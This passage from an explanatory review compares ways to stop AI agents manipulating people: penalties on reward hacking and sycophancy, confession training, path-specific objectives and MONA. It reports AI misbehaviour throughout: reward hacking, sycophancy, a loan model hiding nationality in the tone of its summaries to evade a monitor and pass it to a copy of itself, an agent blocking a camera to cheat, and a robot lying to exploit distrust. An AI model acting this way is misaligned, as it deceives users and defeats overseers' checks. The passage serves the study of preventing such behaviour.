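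reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalised behaviours in the reply).

Every five training steps, Dynalize has a large language model search 32 recent replies and their scores for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. The language model can propose a penalty for one of these flaws, such as asking several questions at once. Another language model checks every new reply against the current list of penalties. Dynalize removes a penalty if none of the replies sampled at a given step triggers it.

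Suppose a reward model gives one counselling reply a score of 1.6 and a plainer reply 1.2 (the numbers are invented). The first reply shows three penalised behaviours and the plainer one shows none. The penalties reduce the first reply's score to 0.1, so training favours the plainer reply.

The researchers trained a language model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They measured quality with separate tests, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for creative writing. Reward-model scores are averages over roughly the last quarter of training:

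| Task | Training reward | Best test score | Final test score | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize lowered the reward-model score in both tasks, which would be a performance loss if that score were the true objective. The test scores rose because the reward model was a proxy for quality, and the penalties corrected some of its mistakes. The trust bonus helped the reconnaissance robot in a similar way when the robot had the wrong model of its partner.

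The final scores overstate the benefit for a developer who would have stopped training at the right time. Without penalties, the counselling model peaked at 3.69 before getting worse, so Dynalize's final 3.80 is only 0.11 better than that peak. In creative writing, the corresponding gain is 1.6 points.

Language models also did the scoring, and they simulated the patients in the counselling conversations. The model that graded the conversations had also proposed the penalties, which could have biased the results. When two other models graded the same counselling conversations, their scores showed gains at least as large.

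Most of the penalties concern style. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" by the end of training, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A few come closer to manipulation. One covers telling patients they have reached an important insight before they have agreed, and another, from a version with longer conversations, covers unearned praise. But Dynalize targets reward hacking in general. Its judge checks the text of a reply for flaws and does not measure its effects on the patient's beliefs or trust.

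Dynalize removes penalties, so it offers some evidence on whether a suppressed behaviour returns. In counselling, it did not restore any of the 20 penalties after removal, but the most common behaviours never disappeared completely, so their penalties stayed in force. In creative writing, it had to restore one of 15, a penalty on excessive length that it first added at step 25 and added again at step 45.

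These counts may miss some returns. Dynalize checks a new penalty for overlap only with those still in force, so a behaviour that comes back after its penalty has ended could receive a new name. In counselling, five penalties introduced between steps 25 and 177 all describe lecturing patients on how a technique or symptom works. Some of these may be the same habit returning, or the overlap check may have let similar penalties through.

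The reward model does not change when a penalty ends, so the old behaviour may still increase the reward. Like the multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning, Dynalize can penalise that behaviour again if it returns, but only while training continues.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward model directly by training a new one with about 15,000 added comparisons that favoured replies without the penalised behaviours. The chatbot's test scores still rose and then fell, and most of the flaws Dynalize then found were different. Fixing known weaknesses did not prevent the chatbot from learning to exploit others, which is a problem for any fixed list of penalties against manipulation.

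### Penalties on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the form of manipulation that researchers most often penalise in language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to agree with people, whether or not they are right, because agreement reliably earns reward.

A penalty can target the emotional side of this. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes the reward

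R = R_helpful − λ · max(0, similarity − τ),

where the similarity is between the emotional tone of the user's message and that of the reply. The suggested values are 0.1 for the weight λ and 0.3 for the threshold τ. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05 points. Below the threshold there is no penalty, so the model has no reason to become hostile.

The paper presents these values as a theoretical baseline. Tone is also a weak sign of manipulation, since a chatbot can endorse a false belief in neutral language. The penalty might instead discourage a warm reply to good news.

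Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score for sycophancy mixes up two failures. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back, or it may ignore the evidence it has been given. They used five reward terms: resisting pressure, following the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in each of five models. Removing the terms one at a time showed that each affected a separate aspect of behaviour.

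A penalty on agreement alone would teach a model to contradict users who are right, so it makes sense to use several terms. But the designer then has to choose five weights instead of one, and the terms can conflict. For example, a model should change its position when a user supplies good new evidence, even though this makes it less consistent.

Penalising individual answers can fail if none of them looks bad. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a model became more sycophantic after training on data in which very few examples seemed sycophantic on their own. Filtering the data and penalising individual answers did not help.

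The researchers had more success with a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that corresponded to sycophancy and, during training, penalised the model for relying on it. Sycophancy stopped increasing, and the model kept the benefits of the training data.

The same work describes a version for reinforcement learning, with the reward

R − λ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ρₜ,

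where R is the task reward and ρₜ measures how strongly the unwanted concept is active at the t-th word or part of a word. This has the form of a shaped reward, but the penalty depends on what happens inside the model instead of on the reply.

A model could learn to evade this measure, as with other detectors. After the sycophancy training, the researchers could still detect the concept by fitting a new detector. That is reassuring about this model, but it means a developer would need to keep updating the detector.

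All these penalties depend on a judge or detector, and its worst mistakes may be in cases that it rarely sees. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analysed this problem. In their model of training, optimising a reward f changes the probability of a reply x from π(x) to an amount proportional to

π(x)e^(βf(x)),

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward.

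Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative and the judge overrates them enough that βf is 7 points higher for them than for good replies. Training multiplies the odds of a manipulative reply by e⁷, or about 1,100, which raises their share to 92%. A developer who checked the judge on 50 typical replies before training would have a 61% chance of seeing no manipulative ones.

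Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend that people label replies the chatbot might produce after training on the judge's scores, with extra emphasis on rare ones. The developer then corrects the judge before the final training. This reduced reward hacking in a controlled sycophancy task and in writing clinical notes, while labelling the original model's typical replies did not.

This could make a penalty on manipulation more accurate, but human labellers would still have to recognise manipulation. For the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, they would also need to see its conversations with those users.

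### Rewarding a separate confession

A designer can also reward a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties.

A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model being trained loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule. The designer therefore does not have to decide how much task reward to trade for honesty, as they would with an ordinary bonus.

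OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is generally easier for a model than inventing a story that will convince the judge.

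Confessions do not prevent bad behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges. A robot that earned more reward by lying would still lie, and then confess it. If the designer subtracted points from the main reward for each confessed lie, the robot would have a reason to stop confessing.

The tests were also small and did not focus on manipulating users. According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as a model not realising that it had made a mistake. This could be a particular problem with manipulation, because a model that justifies its behaviour as good for the user might not confess to it. When Williams and colleagues let one of their chatbots reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice in this way.

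## Is it better to remove the incentive than to outweigh it?

Most of the bonuses and penalties described so far leave the gain from manipulation in the agent's objective and are meant to outweigh it. A critic can object that this is a bet, since the designer picks a weight, checks that the agent behaves well in the situations available for testing, and hopes the weight is large enough everywhere else.

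In the two-round example, a bonus of 0.05 for right advice kept the robot honest because lying gained only 0.014. Suppose the team later takes the robot somewhere more dangerous, where a right decision is worth 10 points instead of 1. Lying now gains 0.14, more than the 0.05 bonus, so the robot lies, even though it would have been honest in every test at the lower stakes.

A designer who knows the stakes can make the bonus proportional to them, but this does not help if the agent finds an unforeseen way to profit from the person's state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make a similar criticism of "patching", which means changing the reward after someone notices bad behaviour. Patching works only if people can recognise the behaviour as bad, correct the reward without breaking the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious harm. They thought patching was reasonable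 for the systems of the time, but expected it to fail once agents learn strategies that people cannot follow.

The alternative is to train the agent, or have it plan, so that it has nothing to gain from manipulation.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had no influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term *delicate state* for anything that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately, such as a person's political views. Few designers would want to list the views an agent should encourage, so it may be safer to give the agent no incentive to influence people's political views.

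For the advising robot, the delicate state is trust. Two chains of cause and effect connect its advice to its reward:

- advice → this round's decision → this round's reward
- advice → trust → next round's decision → next round's reward

A path-specific objective calculates reward as if the robot's advice had no effect on trust. The designer chooses a baseline for how trust would develop, and the planner calculates the reward each action would produce if trust followed that baseline and everything else responded as usual. An ordinary planner picks the action a that maximises E[U(a, Zₐ)], where U is the total reward and Zₐ is the trust that the action would produce. The path-specific planner maximises E[U(a, Z₀)], where Z₀ is the baseline.

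Suppose the baseline is that trust stays at 0.52. Honest advice in round one is then worth 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.988, and wrong advice is worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.948, so the robot is honest without any bonus. If the stakes grow tenfold, the values become 9.88 and 9.48, and the robot is still honest.

The baseline could also be the trust that a default policy would produce, or the way trust usually drifts. All three baselines lead to the same result here because each one adds the same amount to both options. The results can differ when the delicate state affects some options more than others.

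Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. If the agent instead calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, pushing adds nothing to that reward, so it takes the long path. It still uses the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

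Farquhar and colleagues regard this last behaviour as desirable, since the agent is only adapting to events. For the advising robot it is a serious gap, because the method removes the incentive to create distrust but not the incentive to exploit distrust that already exists. If trust is already 0.32, lying in the final round earns 0.68 on average and honesty earns 0.32, and cutting the arrow from advice to trust changes neither number.

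The gap would matter in the reconnaissance mission, where a path-specific robot would stop misleading people whose trust is slightly above 0.5 but keep misleading anyone below that. Its false advice would go on lowering their trust, a side effect it does not count. A person who started out distrustful would probably end up trusting it about as little as they would trust the robot with no bonus, and less than they would trust the robot with the 2021 bonus.

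Farquhar and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no interest in changing it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They found an unstable case in their own simulation of a recommender system, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommender build loyalty by giving good service. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The drift continued because the simulated users grew keener on whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

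### When influence is the whole job

Choosing which arrow to cut is also difficult. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific training in two small games. In one, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Without a safeguard, a weak player learned to defend, because the opponent takes this as a sign of strength. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision during training, a weak player learned to retreat, which was honest.

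In the other game, a player sees a hidden number and sends a signal to someone who must bet on that number. The player can earn points only through that person's bet. With its influence on the bet removed, the player had nothing to learn from, and all signals were equally good. The reconnaissance robot would have the same problem if its designer removed the arrow from advice to the person's decision, since advising is all the robot does.

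Sahbane and colleagues did better in this game with *shielding*, which rules out deceptive policies instead of changing their reward. The program starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only after checking that the new policy does not deceive the other player in any situation. This produced the best honest policy in both games. An exhaustive check is feasible in games this small, but it may be impossible in realistic ones.

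A designer could approximate a shield for the advising robot with a single rule that its advice must agree with the scan. The rule would apply at any trust level and any stake. Like any method that made the robot fully honest, it would make the team lose points when a distrustful person did the opposite of what the robot advised.

### Planning one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later. A MONA agent maximises only

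rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the current step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval term as a kind of reward shaping, so MONA is partly a bonus too. It differs from the bonuses in earlier sections because the agent does not plan for later rewards. They use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

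How the overseer calculates approval determines whether the advising robot lies. If the overseer assumes that the robot will be honest in round two and bases its approval of each action on the discounted reward that would follow, honesty in round one scores 1.078 and lying scores 0.768, so the robot is honest. If the overseer instead predicts the best reward that any future advice could earn, the score for lying rises to 1.092 and the robot lies again.

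Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the best possible future, a MONA agent follows the best policy for the task. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But when the best policy for the task is manipulative, the result implies that the overseer has to care about more than the task.

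MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. In the last round, with trust at 0.32, the lie gains 0.36 points immediately, so the overseer's disapproval would have to outweigh that gain, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies, because a flattering answer is rewarded at once.

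### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, they used both methods to train a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks with the same rewards.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The ordinary model learned to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

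The second task comes closer to a direct test of penalties. The model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. By design, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The ordinary model avoided the penalty and still scored almost perfectly. It hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

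The penalty alone therefore failed to prevent the behaviour it was meant to stop. But the penalty was weak. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is better evidence against penalising a visible sign of misconduct than against penalties in general.

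The source of the approval mattered as much as the short horizon. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and its decision served as the approval. The model soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to this copy through the tone of its summary. Basing approval on outcomes can therefore undo the benefit of short-sighted training.

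The third setting was a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

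That MONA agent had a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions once. An agent that can barely do the task has few chances to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

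None of the three settings included a person whose trust or beliefs the agent could change, so the evidence that MONA would prevent manipulation of people is indirect.

### The case for keeping a bonus

Methods that ignore an agent's influence on people also ignore the influence that people want. Suppose the advising robot can explain its scan in round one. The explanation takes time worth 0.02 points but raises trust to 0.70 instead of 0.62. For an ordinary planner, the extra trust is worth 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 points, so explaining is worthwhile. For a path-specific planner with trust as the delicate state, explaining only loses 0.02 points. The planner cannot distinguish deserved trust from any other kind. A bonus for gaining trust would encourage the explanation, and so would a MONA overseer who approved of it.

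Path-specific objectives also need a causal model of the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments alone generally cannot show what would have happened with the arrow cut when there is more than one step. The designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions, and must decide which parts of the state are delicate. A bonus needs only a measure of the state, such as a trust rating, although the agent may learn to exploit that measure.

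The reconnaissance robot already has a model of the person, so it could easily hold the person's trust fixed when it plans. But the model could be wrong. If a distrustful person ignores the robot's advice, but the robot assumes they do the opposite, a path-specific robot would keep giving them false advice that never helps. The 2021 bonus partly made up for this mistake, but a correct model of the person would do better.

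Short-sighted training can also reduce performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to Go experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems and suggested better monitoring instead.

Even MONA relied on an ordinary penalty in one of its experiments. The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, describes how the programming model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. This shortcut takes only one step, so MONA did nothing to discourage it. Only the researchers' penalty on long code kept it from being the best strategy under the final reward.

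### Whose preferences should count?

In the robot's mission, the score for a right decision does not depend on the person's opinion of it. But a recommender or chatbot is often rewarded only by the person's approval, which it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what an agent should maximise in that case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores 100 because the first has converted him. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they occur will always convert him. The original Bob would object and the later Bob would approve, and there is no mathematical reason to prioritise either one's preferences.

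Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in their early views |
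| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, as long as the system does not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows quick forms of influence |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose |
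| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives under "natural shifts", along with the earlier penalties on preference shifts. Judging a system's actions by someone's original or natural preferences can still lead the system to change them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

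Clickbait is their counterexample to the idea that making a system short-sighted prevents manipulation. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because people click on it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because disappointed users stop trusting the recommendations. Shortening the planning horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of manipulation but strengthens it for others.

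These small invented cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice or that no better objective exists. Bonuses have the same problem, since a designer who rewards or penalises a change in someone's preferences has already decided which changes are good.

### When each approach looks stronger

A path-specific objective is most attractive when the agent should not steer the state in question, such as a person's political views, and its ordinary behaviour does not affect that state. The designer also needs a model of the person that is good enough to calculate the baseline. This kind of objective is a poor choice for tutoring or therapy, where the system's purpose is to change what someone believes or feels.

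MONA has the advantage when manipulation takes several steps to set up and an overseer can judge each step without waiting for its result. It suits agents whose long-term plans people cannot check, if the designer can accept losing good strategies that the overseer would not have understood. It does little to protect a chatbot's users if a single flattering reply earns the reward.

A bonus is easier to defend when influence is part of the job and the designer can set an upper bound on what manipulation could gain. The reconnaissance mission has such a bound, so a constant weight of 50 points would keep the robot honest at clear-cut sites, at least when considering only the reward from that site. The objection to a fixed weight is hardest to answer for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything, where no bound is known.

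The methods can also be combined. If the reconnaissance robot planned as though its advice could not change trust, a bonus would only have to outweigh the gain from lying at the current site. The designer could calculate that gain from the mission's scores and the robot's estimate of trust, and set the bonus's weight just above it at each site.
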